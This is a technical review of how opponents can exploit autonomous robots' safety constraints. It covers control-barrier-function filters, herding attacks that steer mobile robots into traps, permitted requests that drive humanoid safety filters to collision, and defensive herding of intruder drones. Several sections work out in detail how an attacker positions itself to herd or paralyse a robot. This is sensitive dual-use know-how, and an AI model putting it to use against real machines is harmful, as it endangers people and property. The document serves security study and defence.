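# When adversaries exploit an autonomous system's own safety constraints

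## Safety constraints and how an opponent can use them

Autonomous cars, ships, aircraft, spacecraft and robots operate under safety constraints, which are conditions they must never break, such as keeping a minimum distance from other objects. These constraints usually prevent accidents, but they also make a system's reactions easy to predict. An opponent who can predict how a system will react to an obstacle can place one to cause the reaction they want. This differs from hacking because the software still runs as its designers intended.

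Xue and Figueroa (2025), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, tested a small case of this in a laboratory. They gave a Fetch, a wheeled research robot, a goal on the far side of a room while a person walked about trying to block its path. A motion-capture system tracked the positions and velocities of both, so poor sensing was hardly an issue. The robot never hit the person with either of the safety layers tested. With a standard layer, it also never reached the goal in five runs. With a modified layer, which also required the robot to keep some sideways speed around the obstacle, it reached the goal every time, in 12 to 14 seconds on average depending on the version. Five runs is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck.

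### Zones, avoidance and fallbacks

The simplest safety behaviour is to respect a keep-out zone, a region around an object that the system must not enter. The International Space Station has a 200-metre keep-out sphere and a larger ellipsoid, 4 by 2 kilometres, that also governs how vehicles approach, according to The Planetary Society's *International Space Station approach zones*.

Collision avoidance deals with moving objects. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026) models drone fleets in which each drone moves away from every neighbour along the line between them, strongly at short range and perhaps not at all beyond a sensing radius. Cars with adaptive cruise control keep a time gap, so at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a two-second gap means 50 metres to the vehicle ahead. Designers often build collision avoidance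 separately from the layer that carries out the mission, so that no mission command can switch it off. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that collision avoidance will keep reacting when the reaction no longer helps the mission.

A fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue safely, such as stopping, pulling over or returning home. Regulators have recently had to describe fallbacks in writing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the approval of the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists a proposed amendment from the month before that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new phrase seems better, because a car that stops in a live lane reduces some risks and creates others.

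A particular observation triggers each of these behaviours, so anyone who controls that observation has some control over the machine.

### The safety filter

Many research robots enforce their constraints with a safety filter, a software layer that checks each planned action and replaces any that would violate the constraints with the nearest action that satisfies them. The Fetch's filter ran 20 times a second.

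The filter takes two inputs. One is the action that the planner proposes, u_ref, which for a wheeled robot might be a velocity. The other is a safety measure h(x), a number that depends on the state x of the robot and its surroundings. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero on the boundary and negative in violation. For a robot that must stay one metre from an obstacle, h can simply be the distance minus one metre. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

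choose u to minimise ‖u − u_ref‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ · h(x)

The constraint limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller. With γ = 0.5 per second, a robot five metres from the obstacle has h = 4 and may close the gap at up to 2 metres per second. At two metres it may close at up to 0.5 metres per second, and at one metre it may not close at all. A robot that always obeys the inequality keeps h at or above h(0)·e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. If noise pushes the robot over the boundary, h turns negative, the right-hand side turns positive, and the robot has to back out. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form, in which other increasing functions of h can replace γh.

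When u_ref satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, for a stationary obstacle and a robot that can move in any direction, the filter reduces only the part of the velocity that points at the obstacle. An obstacle's own motion also changes h, so an advancing obstacle can force the robot to retreat.

The guarantee holds only if the filter has fresh estimates of the state, corrective actions that the machine can physically perform and a fallback for when the optimisation fails (see the survey *Physical AI*, 2026). The optimisation can fail when obstacles close in on a robot from two sides, because there may be no action that satisfies both constraints.

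One common answer is to relax the constraint with a slack variable, s ≥ 0. The constraint becomes dh/dt ≥ −γh − s, which always has a solution, and the filter adds a penalty w·s² to the quantity it minimises. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several filters for humanoid robots that work this way, and reports that a low weight w lets the robot follow its planner more closely but allows more violation. With a squared penalty, no finite w prevents violation entirely. Suppose the robot is at the boundary, the planner proposes 2 metres per second towards the obstacle, and w = 9. The filter minimises its total by choosing s = 0.2, so the robot enters the forbidden region at 0.2 metres per second, even though it could have stopped.

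Ames and colleagues add slack to the task constraint, so the goal gives way when it conflicts with the safety constraint. The relaxed filters that Bao and colleagues describe add slack to the safety constraint instead. An opponent who creates a conflict will tend to make a robot with the first design stall and one with the second collide.

### Safety without progress

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. This report uses the word "progress" for liveness, meaning the requirement that the system eventually completes its task. One of Lamport's examples of a safety property is that a program, given correct input, cannot stop without producing the correct output. A program that loops forever satisfies this property because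 it never stops.

The robot's equivalent is to stand still. If the obstacle is stationary and u = 0, then h does not change. The constraint reduces to 0 ≥ −γh, which holds whenever h is not negative, so it never requires the robot to move again.

A filter stays as close as it can to u_ref, so it does not simply stop the robot, but it can still slow it almost to a standstill. Xue and Figueroa prove that if the planner keeps aiming straight at a static obstacle, the filtered velocity shrinks to zero as the robot nears the boundary. The planned velocity has no sideways component for the filter to preserve, so the robot avoids hitting the obstacle but does not get round it. In the example above, a robot that starts 4 metres from the boundary and always approaches at the permitted rate is within 3 centimetres of it after ten seconds, moving at little more than a centimetre per second.

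A stationary round obstacle traps the robot only if the robot, obstacle and goal line up exactly, which rarely happens by chance. A person can sidestep to restore the alignment whenever the robot drifts out of it. That is probably what happened to the Fetch, although the proof covers only stationary obstacles. Robots can also get stuck without an opponent. The standard filter failed in all five runs that started inside a C-shaped cluster of obstacles. In simulated crowds, with the filter and a simple planner, the robot avoided every collision but reached the goal in only 40% of runs. An opponent therefore usually only has to find a failure that already happens by accident and cause it deliberately.

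### What an opponent can gain

Herding means using a system's avoidance behaviour to steer it to a place the opponent has chosen. Petruzziello and colleagues use herding defensively, in a scenario where an attacker has hijacked one drone in a fleet and can set its destination but cannot switch off its collision avoidance. The other drones position themselves so that their combined repulsion keeps the hijacked drone inside a permitted region or moves it towards a destination they have chosen. The paper supports the method with mathematical analysis and simulation. The same positioning would work equally well for an attacker trying to herd a drone that has not been hijacked.

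Paralysis means using a system's caution to make it stop or give up its task. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, argue that commercial driving software is especially vulnerable to it because designers lean towards stopping, since a single fatal crash can ruin a company but a needless stop cannot. They point to a video of a Waymo driverless car that was stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block the road. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to come out. No official report gave a cause, but Wan and colleagues suspect the planning software because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly.

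An opponent may aim only to waste the system's fuel or time. Progress, as defined above, has no deadline, so a delivery robot that arrives three hours late still meets both the safety and progress requirements, even though such delays could put its owner out of business. A spacecraft usually cannot refuel, so every unnecessary dodge shortens its working life.

The most dangerous thing an opponent can gain is a state in which the system has no safe action left. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that seem to break no constraint now can lead to states where disaster is unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, a crash is unavoidable even though the car has not touched anything yet.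 A careful designer therefore makes the safe set smaller than the set of states that look acceptable. In one method that Ames and colleagues describe, the designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, works out the smallest clearance that would occur if the system started it now, and uses that number as h. This works well for walls, but with an opponent it is only as good as the forecast of where everything else will be during the manoeuvre. The optimisation-based filters that Bao and colleagues studied make no forecast and optimise only the current step.

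### How an opponent sets off a rule

The simplest method is to block the system's way, as the person who obstructed the Fetch did, or to place an object nearby, such as a cardboard box at the roadside. Wan and colleagues count a car's change of plan as a vulnerability when the object does not justify it under ordinary driving norms, as when the car stops permanently for a box that is off the road. They do not count a stop for a box directly ahead, because the car is behaving correctly. This distinction is useful for finding bugs but less reassuring to an operator, because an opponent can also exploit correct stops.

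An opponent can instead fake the signal that triggers a safety constraint. Automatic emergency braking and cruise control tend to act on simple thresholds, and *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) studies what happens when the objects that cross those thresholds exist only in the data from the car's laser scanner. The British artist James Bridle made a low-technology version in *Autonomous Trap 001* (2017) by pouring salt around a car in a solid and a dotted circle, which together form a no-entry marking in every direction. The logic is sound, since a car that strictly obeyed road markings could not drive out, but the trap was an artwork and is not evidence about any commercial system.

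Attackers can also use faked signals without exploiting safety rules. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) led camera-based cars off their routes to stop at places the attacker had chosen. The result resembles herding, but the attack deceived the car's vision and didn't need an avoidance rule to misfire.

The last way an opponent can use a safety constraint is to make legitimate requests. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), a survey of robot risks, separates misuse of a robot's intended capabilities from attacks on its technical components, and this method is a form of misuse. Bao and colleagues imagine a hospital robot taking medication to a patient when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The scheduler inserts the errand, and the detour leaves the robot in a posture or position from which its safety filter can no longer prevent a collision. Each request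 was permitted, so there would be little in a security log to suggest an attack.

The right repair depends on whether the object that triggers the constraint is fake or real. Better sensors, or a cross-check between two kinds of sensor, may expose a phantom object, but they don't help with a real person standing in a doorway, because the robot already detects that person correctly.

### Best response

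Game theory has a standard description of an opponent who knows the rule. In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits to an action first, and the other, the follower, observes it and then chooses. The follower's best response is the action that serves the follower best given what the leader has committed to. If r is the safety rule, a is an action open to the opponent and J(r, a) is how much the opponent gains, then

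BR(r) = the action a that maximises J(r, a)

The designer of an autonomous system is a leader in this sense, because the rule ships with the product and the opponent moves afterwards. If several actions are equally good for the opponent, a cautious designer assumes that the opponent will pick the one that hurts the designer most.

To compute a best response, an opponent needs to know how the system will react to each possible move. With a published rule, the opponent can work out each reaction, compare the results and choose the best move. The opponent needs to know little else. In the drone game, the defenders know the target's position, its repulsion rule and the limits on the hijacker's commands. They do not know which command the hijacker will give, so they plan for the worst one.

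Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection, because an observer can infer it from the robot's predictable behaviour. Suppose an observer doesn't know that the robot discussed earlier has γ = 0.5 and a one-metre safety distance. The observer stands in front of it and notes that it approaches at no more than 1 metre per second from three metres away, and no more than 0.5 metres per second from two. If the filter has the linear form above, the permitted speed is γ times the difference between the current distance and the safety distance, so two measurements are enough to solve for both unknowns. Real measurements are noisy and real rules are more complicated, so the observer would need more than two measurements, but not access to the source code. An opponent can also do a lot of damage with a response that is far from the best. The person blocking the Fetch only had to keep walking into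 its path.

Designers have good reason to keep the machine predictable, because other drivers, pedestrians and ships' crews stay safe partly by anticipating what it will do. A more promising defense than unpredictability is to assume that opponents will learn the safety rule, and to choose a rule that still works when an opponent plays its best response. The system's exploitability is how much worse it does its job against such an opponent than in ordinary conditions, and it can be very large even if the system has never had a collision.

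## A mobile robot pushed into a trap by its own obstacle avoidance

*Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) describes an early and fairly complete herding attack. The victim is a robot driving across open ground to a goal. The attacker is a second robot that has no access to the victim's software or communications and never touches it. It poses as an obstacle, learns how the victim reacts, and uses those reactions to move the victim to a chosen spot, such as a pothole, a cage or a place with no radio signal. Earlier that year, the same researchers had published a conference paper on robots that move in formation, *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Formation Control with Obstacle-avoidance*.

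### The rule the attacker exploits

One of the two avoidance rules they attacked is the artificial potential field, in which every nearby obstacle pushes the robot away. If ρ is the distance to the obstacle and ρ₀ is the range at which the robot starts to react, the push is a velocity

u_rep = k · (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) / ρ², pointing away from the obstacle, when ρ ≤ ρ₀

and zero at longer range. The constant k sets its strength. The robot adds this push to a pull towards its goal and drives at the sum of the two.

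With k = 1 and ρ₀ = 2 metres, the push is 0.07 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, 0.5 at 1 metre and 6 at half a metre, which is faster than most small robots can drive. An attacker sets the strength of the push by choosing its distance from the robot, and the direction by choosing which side to stand on. Suppose the goal lies to the north, its pull is 1 metre per second, and the attacker wants the robot to go west. If the attacker stands about 0.76 metres to the north-east of the robot, the push is 1.41 metres per second to the south-west. The southward part of the push cancels the pull of the goal, and the robot drives due west at 1 metre per second.

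An attacker that knows the formula can solve for the right position this way. Li and colleagues also attacked the dynamic window approach, which has no such formula. The robot simulates many combinations of speed and turning rate, scores each for heading, clearance and speed, and follows the one with the best score. To handle both rules, and others, Li and colleagues had the attacker learn how the robot reacts by watching it.

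### Learning the reactions

The robot drives straight at its goal when left alone, so a change of heading shows that it has detected the attacker. The attacker approaches from the front and then from each side to find how far away and at what angles the robot reacts. After each disturbance, the robot turns back and drives straight at its goal again. These straight paths all lead to the same point, so the attacker can locate the goal from a few of them (Li and colleagues used three).

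The attacker then moves to various positions within range and records what the robot does next. It fits a model to these records using support vector regression, a standard curve-fitting method that ignores small errors. The model predicts how the robot will react to an obstacle in a given position, but it can't be run backwards to find the position that produces a given reaction. At each step the attacker therefore samples possible positions, predicts the reaction to each, and picks the one that should bring the robot closest to the trap. This is a best response to an estimate of the robot's rule, calculated one step at a time.

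The paper assumes that the attacker is faster than the victim and observes it without error, and that the victim cannot detect the attack. A later revision, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance*, allows for random observation errors.

### When the attack works

The attacker has to stay on the same side of the robot's line of travel as the goal, with the trap on the other side. Obstacle avoidance then turns the robot away from the goal while goal-seeking turns it back, and the attacker can adjust the balance between the two. If the attacker and the goal end up on opposite sides, both behaviors turn the robot towards the goal.

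For a robot that steers like a car, this rules out some trap locations. In the revised paper, the excluded region is roughly a wedge behind the robot's starting point, plus the insides of its tightest turning circles on either side. Li and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds for a trap anywhere else. (The theorem in the first version states this condition backwards, but its proof makes the meaning clear.) The proof assumes the attacker can keep finding positions that bring the robot closer to the trap, which an attacker with a poor model of the robot's reactions might not manage. A robot that can move in any direction has no excluded region, but it can also change direction suddenly, so the attacker has to be more agile.

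They simulated two strategies against a car-like robot that used the dynamic window approach. One minimises the length of the robot's path to the trap. The other minimises how often the attacker moves, because an obstacle that keeps moving nearby might raise an alarm. Li and colleagues report these results:

| Distance from goal to trap | Strategy | Steps to reach the trap | Steps on which the attacker moved | Distance the robot drove under attack |
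|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | Shortest path | 89 | All | 5.52 m |
| 7 m | Fewest moves | 169 | 20 | 6.56 m |
| 22 m | Shortest path | 296 | All | 18.35 m |
| 22 m | Fewest moves | 509 | 78 | 20.43 m |

The attacker can stand still because the robot takes some time to get round an obstacle and back on course, and it may be heading towards the trap during that time.

A cruder attacker that kept pushing the robot in one direction failed because its prediction errors built up and it didn't plan where to stand next. The person who blocked the Fetch robot only had to walk into its path, so stopping a robot seems to be much easier than steering it.

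The revised paper also tests the attack with small robots on a 5-by-3-metre laboratory floor. The attacker could drive at 43 centimetres per second, twice as fast as the victim. After 200 observations, it had overestimated the victim's detection range by 13% and placed the victim's goal about 8 centimetres from its true position. These estimates were accurate enough for the attacker to drive the victim to within 22 centimetres of a trap 2 metres from that goal, with two other obstacles on the floor. Using the fewest-moves strategy, the attacker moved on 507 of 1,164 steps, a much larger share than in simulation. These are single demonstrations, so they give no success rate. Ceiling cameras tracked both robots, whereas an attacker outdoors would have to rely on its own sensors.

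Li and colleagues leave defence to future work. Their fewest-moves strategy makes the attacker less conspicuous, but it may be less stealthy than it looks, because the robot still spends 169 or 509 steps being driven away from where it should be going. Checking the robot's own progress would probably reveal the attack sooner than checking for suspicious obstacles.

### The same push through a safety filter

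A safety filter gives an attacker much the same control, and the size of the push follows directly from the constraint. Suppose the robot controls its velocity u directly. Let d be the vector from the attacker to the robot, v the attacker's velocity and R the safety distance. Engineers often use the squared distance for the safety measure, because it is easy to differentiate:

h = ‖d‖² − R², so dh/dt = 2d · (u − v)

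Putting this into the filter's constraint, dh/dt ≥ −γh, and dividing by 2‖d‖ gives

robot's retreat speed ≥ attacker's approach speed − γh / (2‖d‖)

where both speeds are measured along the line between them. Take R = 2 metres and γ = 1 per second, with an attacker 2.1 metres away approaching at 1 metre per second. Then h = 4.41 − 4 = 0.41, and the robot must retreat at no less than 1 − 0.41/4.2, or about 0.90 metres per second.

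The planner's proposal doesn't appear in this inequality, so the robot retreats at 0.90 metres per second whether the planner proposes to stand still or to drive straight at the attacker to reach a goal behind it. Even a parked robot has to start moving once this attacker is 3.24 metres away. If the attacker starts at 2.1 metres and keeps coming while the planner keeps aiming at the goal, the robot will have backed up about 9.9 metres after ten seconds. The gap shrinks towards 2 metres but never reaches it, so the robot satisfies its safety constraint throughout.

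The filter doesn't alter sideways motion, because moving at right angles to the line between the robots doesn't change the distance between them at that instant. This makes the robot harder for the attacker to steer. Suppose again that the goal is to the north and the planner proposes 1 metre per second in that direction. An attacker approaching from the west pushes the robot east, but the robot keeps all of its northward speed and gets past.

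Approaching from the north-west works better. At a distance of 2.1 metres, an approach speed of about 0.8 metres per second is enough to make the filter require a retreat of 0.71 metres per second to the south-east. The nearest permitted velocity is then 1 metre per second due east. This puts the attacker and the goal both on the robot's left, which matches the condition that Li and colleagues found for quite different avoidance rules.

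### Filters that ignore the attacker's motion

Some filters treat every obstacle as stationary, which amounts to setting v to zero. At 2.1 metres, such a filter lets the robot approach at up to 0.10 metres per second but doesn't require it to retreat. An attacker moving at 1 metre per second comes within the 2-metre safety distance about a tenth of a second later. If the two machines touch at that distance, the attacker hits the robot instead of herding it.

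The robot may avoid a collision if the 2 metres include a margin. Once h is negative, even this filter makes the robot back away. If the attacker approaches at a steady 1 metre per second, the gap settles at 1.24 metres, and the robot then retreats as fast as the attacker advances. With a generous margin, the attacker therefore herds the robot again instead of colliding with it, though the robot violates the safety constraint throughout.

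Designers have good reason to include the obstacle's velocity. *Dynamic Collision Avoidance Using Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared a velocity-based filter with a distance-based one, and the velocity-based filter did much better in simulation when obstacles were fast and close. But the velocity term that helps prevent these collisions also lets an attacker steer the robot without violating the robot's safety constraint.

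How much control an attacker gets depends on the filter's design. The collision cone, a velocity-based design, forbids any motion that would end in a collision if robot and obstacle both held their course, even if they are far apart and closing slowly. *SC3BF* (Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu, 2026) relaxes this by letting the robot approach an obstacle at a rate that grows with the distance and with its own speed. Among 20 randomly moving obstacles, the simulated robot reached its goal in 92% of runs with the relaxed filter, against 22% with the original cone. In successful runs, the relaxed filter also altered the planner's proposals only about a ninth as much. An opponent probably has less control over a robot whose filter intervenes less, but this is a guess, because the obstacles in these tests kept a constant velocity and weren't trying to steer the robot. Even without an opponent, the relaxed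 filter's success rate fell to 27% among 100 obstacles.

### When a faster robot escapes

An attacker needs speed to get round to the correct side of the robot, which is presumably why Li and colleagues assume that it is faster than the robot. But it has to approach at less than full speed. If the robot in the filter example can only move at 0.5 metres per second and the attacker approaches at 1, then within 2.56 metres the robot has no available velocity that satisfies the constraint, and the attacker violates the safety distance instead of herding the robot. Some attackers may want that outcome. Bao and colleagues' attacks on humanoid robots, for example, lead the robot to a point where its filter can't prevent a collision.

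A robot that is faster than its attacker can retreat as fast as the filter requires and still move sideways. If its top speed is 2 metres per second and the filter requires it to retreat at 1 metre per second, it can move sideways at √(2² − 1²), or about 1.7 metres per second. An attacker limited to 1 metre per second can't keep up, so the robot can get round it.

The filter won't add this sideways motion, so the planner has to propose going around the attacker. If the planner always aims straight at the goal and the attacker stands exactly in the way, the faster robot backs up just like the slower one. The attacker can also stand on the goal instead of herding the robot, and a robot that must stay 2 metres away will never arrive, however fast it is.

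### Attackers that know the filter

The robot in Li and colleagues' attack had to learn the victim's rule, but an attacker that already knows the rule can skip this stage. Postik's 2025 student project at Arizona State University, *Uncovering the Dangers of Control Barrier Functions in Autonomous Robots*, examined this possibility for filters based on control barrier functions. This is the engineers' term for safety measures such as h. In the project's simulation, an adversary robot herds a victim to an undesirable location without touching it. The adversary's controller uses the victim's state and the output of the victim's filter.

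The project's poster describes the method and a plan to vary the parameters and propose countermeasures, but gives no results. It cites a 2025 paper by Postik and seven co-authors, *Real-Time Herding Attacks against Mobile Robots with Control Barrier Functions*, which does not appear to be publicly available. The idea is plausible given the calculation above, but no published evidence yet shows how often it works. The project's supervisor, Ozgur Ozmen, also co-authored *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* with Yeke, Pant and colleagues. That work is better documented and includes herding robots with false position messages.

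Research on herding robots for protective purposes provides more evidence. In *Noncooperative Herding With Control Barrier Functions* (Grover, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), "dog" robots keep a flock of "sheep" out of a protected zone. Here the dogs use the barrier function, solving a small optimisation problem at each step to find velocities that will make the sheep move away from the zone. The paper proves that a solution exists for one dog and one sheep, and reports high success rates in simulation for two dogs against as many as ten sheep. *Distributed Multirobot Control for Non-Cooperative Herding* (Mohanty, Grover and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to real robots. Three dogs herded up to five sheep under central control, and five dogs herded five sheep under distributed control. The sheep don't cooperate with the dogs, but they aren't trying to outwit them either.

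### Herding intruders

Defenders can also exploit the obstacle avoidance of a drone that enters forbidden airspace, which may itself be an adversary. *Herding an Adversarial Attacker to a Safe Area for Defending Safety-Critical Infrastructure* (2019) proposed this for crowded urban areas at about the same time as the attack by Li and colleagues. Herding is appealing because shooting a drone down over a city can injure people below, and jamming its radio link does little if the drone flies itself.

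*Dual-Stage Safe Herding Framework for Adversarial Attacker in Dynamic Environment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into capture and escort. The defending drones first form a ring around the intruder. They then move a virtual fence, a polygon with one defender guarding each side, towards a safe area. The intruder has to move with the fence or approach a defender.

Speed matters here as well, and the paper assumes that the defenders are faster. Let α be the intruder's top speed divided by a defender's. The places that the intruder can reach before that defender form a circle with radius

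α / (1 − α²) × the distance between them

If they are 10 metres apart, the radius is 6.7 metres when the intruder is half as fast and 47 metres when it is 90% as fast. Defenders that are only slightly faster therefore leave the intruder a lot of room unless they start close to it or cover one another's gaps. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which several pursuers cooperate to encircle a faster opponent. This helps defenders, but it also means that a robot fast enough to escape one attacker may not escape a group.

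The framework has so far worked only in simulation, and it depends on the intruder avoiding collisions. Wang and colleagues argue that autonomous intruders often avoid defenders so that they survive long enough to complete their mission. They also note that a drone with a smaller avoidance radius is more aggressive, and that too few defenders may fail to contain it. An operator who expects herding could shrink that radius, or switch avoidance off near the target and accept the risk of a crash.

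## A humanoid robot led by ordinary requests to where its safety filter fails

The opponent in the October 2026 study by Bao and colleagues makes only permitted requests, like the hospital visitor in the first section who asks the robot for a glass of water. The attack counts as successful if the robot safely completes the requested task but then fails its original task, which it would have completed without the request.

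A humanoid can put its wrist in the same place with its arm in many different positions, and a safety filter that works in one of them may fail in another. The attacker can't set the joints directly, but they can choose a point for the hand to reach, and the robot's own controller then sets the joints to reach it.

The attacker needs to know a lot in advance, including the filter, its settings, the positions of the obstacles and the task to disrupt. Bao and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy an identical robot and reverse-engineer its software. They also assume that the robot's scheduler will insert a new request into work already in progress, but they don't say how an attacker would make it do so. This is a large assumption, because a robot that finishes one job before starting the next isn't vulnerable to this form of the attack. They report that the filters they tested were not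 yet standard in humanoids.

### The seven filters

The seven filters differ in when the constraint applies and in what happens when constraints conflict.

The control barrier function (CBF) filter, the kind described in the first section, applies its constraint all the time. The safe set algorithm (SSA) intervenes only once the robot reaches the boundary of the safe region, and then requires the safety measure to recover at a fixed rate. The sublevel safe set algorithm (SSS) also intervenes only once the robot reaches the boundary, but the rate it requires grows with the size of the violation. Bao and colleagues call this required rate the escape rate.

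These three filters have hard constraints. R-CBF, R-SSA and R-SSS are versions with slack, which lets the robot violate a constraint in exchange for a penalty. The seventh filter, p-SSA, first finds the smallest amount of slack that makes the constraints compatible, and only then considers the planner's command. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) introduced p-SSA as a method that needs no tuning. Sun and Liu also co-wrote the attack study that broke it.

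### When no action satisfies the filter

Humanoids need slack because their constraints often conflict. Chen and colleagues model the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, as 19 spheres. With ten obstacles nearby, each sphere must stay clear of each obstacle, which gives 190 constraints, and 29 pairs of spheres must also stay clear of each other.

Sometimes a collision is unavoidable, as when something moves towards a robot that has no room to get away. In other cases an escape exists but the filter fails to find it. If a robot reaches between two shelves and its wrist is too close to both, one constraint requires the wrist to move up and the other requires it to move down. The filter then has no solution, although the robot could pull its arm straight out. How fast a hand can retreat also depends on the arm's posture, so the robot may be able to reach the escape rate with one arm but not the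 other. In Chen and colleagues' tests, plain SSA sent the planner's command to the robot unfiltered whenever it found no solution.

### Settings that suit one situation and not another

An escape rate can be too low to prevent a collision or too high for the robot to achieve. Suppose a filter has to keep a robot's hand 5 centimetres from a shelf. A moving arm takes time to stop, so the safety measure also includes speed:

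h = distance − 0.05 m − (0.1 s × approach speed)

When h is negative, SSA requires it to rise at the escape rate. When the hand approaches the shelf at 1 metre per second, h reaches zero 15 centimetres away. If the filter engages there and the arm can brake hard enough, the hand stays at least 5 centimetres from the shelf.

Suppose the filter engages late, when the hand is 6 centimetres away and moving at 1 metre per second, and the planner keeps aiming at the shelf. With an escape rate of 0.1 metres per second, the filter first brakes at 11 metres per second squared, then eases off as the hand slows. The hand hits the shelf about a tenth of a second later, even though h has been rising the whole time, as the filter requires. With an escape rate of 0.5, the hand stops 1.5 centimetres short of the shelf, but the arm has to brake at 15 metres per second squared. If the arm can brake at no more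 than 12, the filter has no solution, even though steady braking at 12 would have stopped the hand in 4.2 centimetres.

Bao and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated attack on SSA. In the original task, the robot moved its right arm from below an obstacle in front of its chest to the obstacle's left. They added a stop to the right of the obstacle. On the next leg, the arm approached the obstacle too fast for the escape rate and hit it, although the filter had already engaged. Raising the escape rate prevented the failure, but raising it further brought the failure back. At the highest settings, the part of the arm closest to the obstacle switched between wrist and elbow, and at some moments that part couldn't retreat as fast as the filter required. Only a narrow range of settings stopped this attack, and the range changes with the task and the obstacle.

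This also explains how an attack can succeed against p-SSA, the filter that supposedly needs no tuning. The filter removes the need to choose a slack weight, but it still has an escape rate, which Chen and colleagues fixed at 0.5 in all their tests.

Even when nobody is attacking, the best choice of filter can depend on how many obstacles surround the robot. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, ran several filters on a simulated G1 among 5, 15 and 30 obstacles. With 15 obstacles, the CBF filter had the fewest time steps in collision, at 35, against 168 for a filter called SMA. With 30 obstacles, SMA had slightly fewer than CBF, at 96 against 106. No filter was best at every obstacle count, though the exact ranking means little because they tested only one type of task.

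### A filter that considers only the current step

Even with a well-chosen escape rate, the filters can resolve one conflict by moving towards a worse one, because they don't forecast. A filter might, for example, steer a hand away from a shelf by folding the arm into a posture from which it can't retreat from the next obstacle. Once the robot is in that posture, a better proposal from the planner doesn't help, because the proposal only affects which safe action the filter picks. Whether a safe action exists depends on the robot's state, surroundings and physical limits, and on the filter's settings.

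### The attacks that worked

Bao and colleagues first looked for attacks in simulated scenes with a single obstacle. They tried inserted goals at 5-centimetre intervals in a cube 30 centimetres wide, and for each goal they searched for an obstacle position that would interfere only with the last leg of the journey. They found at least one working attack on every filter. This shows that such failures exist, but because they chose the obstacle's position as well as the request, it doesn't show that the failures are common in rooms nobody has arranged.

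They then reproduced one randomly chosen attack per filter on a real G1, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle. Each time, the real robot failed in the same way as the simulated one. This is good evidence that the failures aren't simulation errors, although one attack per filter is too few to estimate a success rate. They kept the trial small partly because a collision could ruin a robot that costs about $50,000.

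For harder scenes, they built SIREN, a program that searches for damaging requests in simulation. It works inside *SPARK* (2025), an open-source benchmark for humanoid safety. SIREN samples points for the robot's hand to reach and discards any that the robot can't reach safely. It then simulates each remaining request followed by the original task, and scores a collision highest, then a task that runs out of time, then a near miss. It concentrates the next batch around the highest-scoring points. Each search ran up to 125 trials and took about an hour on average on an Apple M3 processor.

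With the same budget, SIREN found 3,277 working attacks, 1.86 times as many as the 1,760 found by random search. This ratio agrees with the paper's introduction, but the results do not support the abstract's figure of three times as many. In a smaller discrepancy, the text describes 35 vulnerable scenarios, five for each filter, while the results table lists 40, and its percentages fit 40 searches of 125 trials each. On that basis, 65.5% of SIREN's trials and 35.2% of the random ones produced a working attack. The attack totals appear to include tasks that timed out as well as collisions.

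The random search result may be more worrying. Random search found an attack in every scenario, and about a third of its trials worked, so a user could easily cause a failure by accident in these scenes. An attacker might also need neither SIREN nor much knowledge of the filter.

Bao and colleagues included only scenarios where they already knew a planted request would reliably cause a failure, so the success rates don't measure how many ordinary rooms and tasks are vulnerable. They acknowledge that they can't estimate this and that many scenarios have no working attack. The second point is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere in the paper that an adversary can always steer a robot that has a one-step filter into a state with no solution.

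### Defences

Bao and colleagues propose several defences but don't test any of them. The easiest is to stop the scheduler from inserting requests into tasks it has already scheduled. This blocks the attack as they define it but makes the robot somewhat less flexible. They add that attackers can't predict future tasks, but this seems optimistic for a hospital where the medication round starts at the same time every day. An attacker could submit a request just before the round, and the robot would start the round in whatever posture the request left it.

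Another proposal is to adjust the filter's settings to each task and room, but Bao and colleagues say no general method exists for finding the right ones. Learning the safety measure from data doesn't remove the problem. Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2CBF*, tested a learned filter on a simulated car. The filter succeeded in every run with the two obstacles it had trained on, but in only 11% of runs with a single obstacle in a new position.

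A monitor could also halt the robot when it hits something. This can't prevent the first contact, and halting is itself dangerous for a humanoid. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues point out that the emergency stop that engineers can certify cuts the power, and a robot that has to balance would then fall over.

SIREN suggests a further defence, which Bao and colleagues don't discuss. The operator could simulate each new request followed by the robot's remaining task, and refuse the request if the simulation fails. SIREN's trials took about half a minute each, which is probably an acceptable delay when someone asks for a glass of water. Rejecting requests close to obstacles would be quicker but less reliable, since SIREN did slightly worse when it started its search there. The simulation would need an accurate map of the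 room, and it wouldn't account for a person who walked in afterwards.
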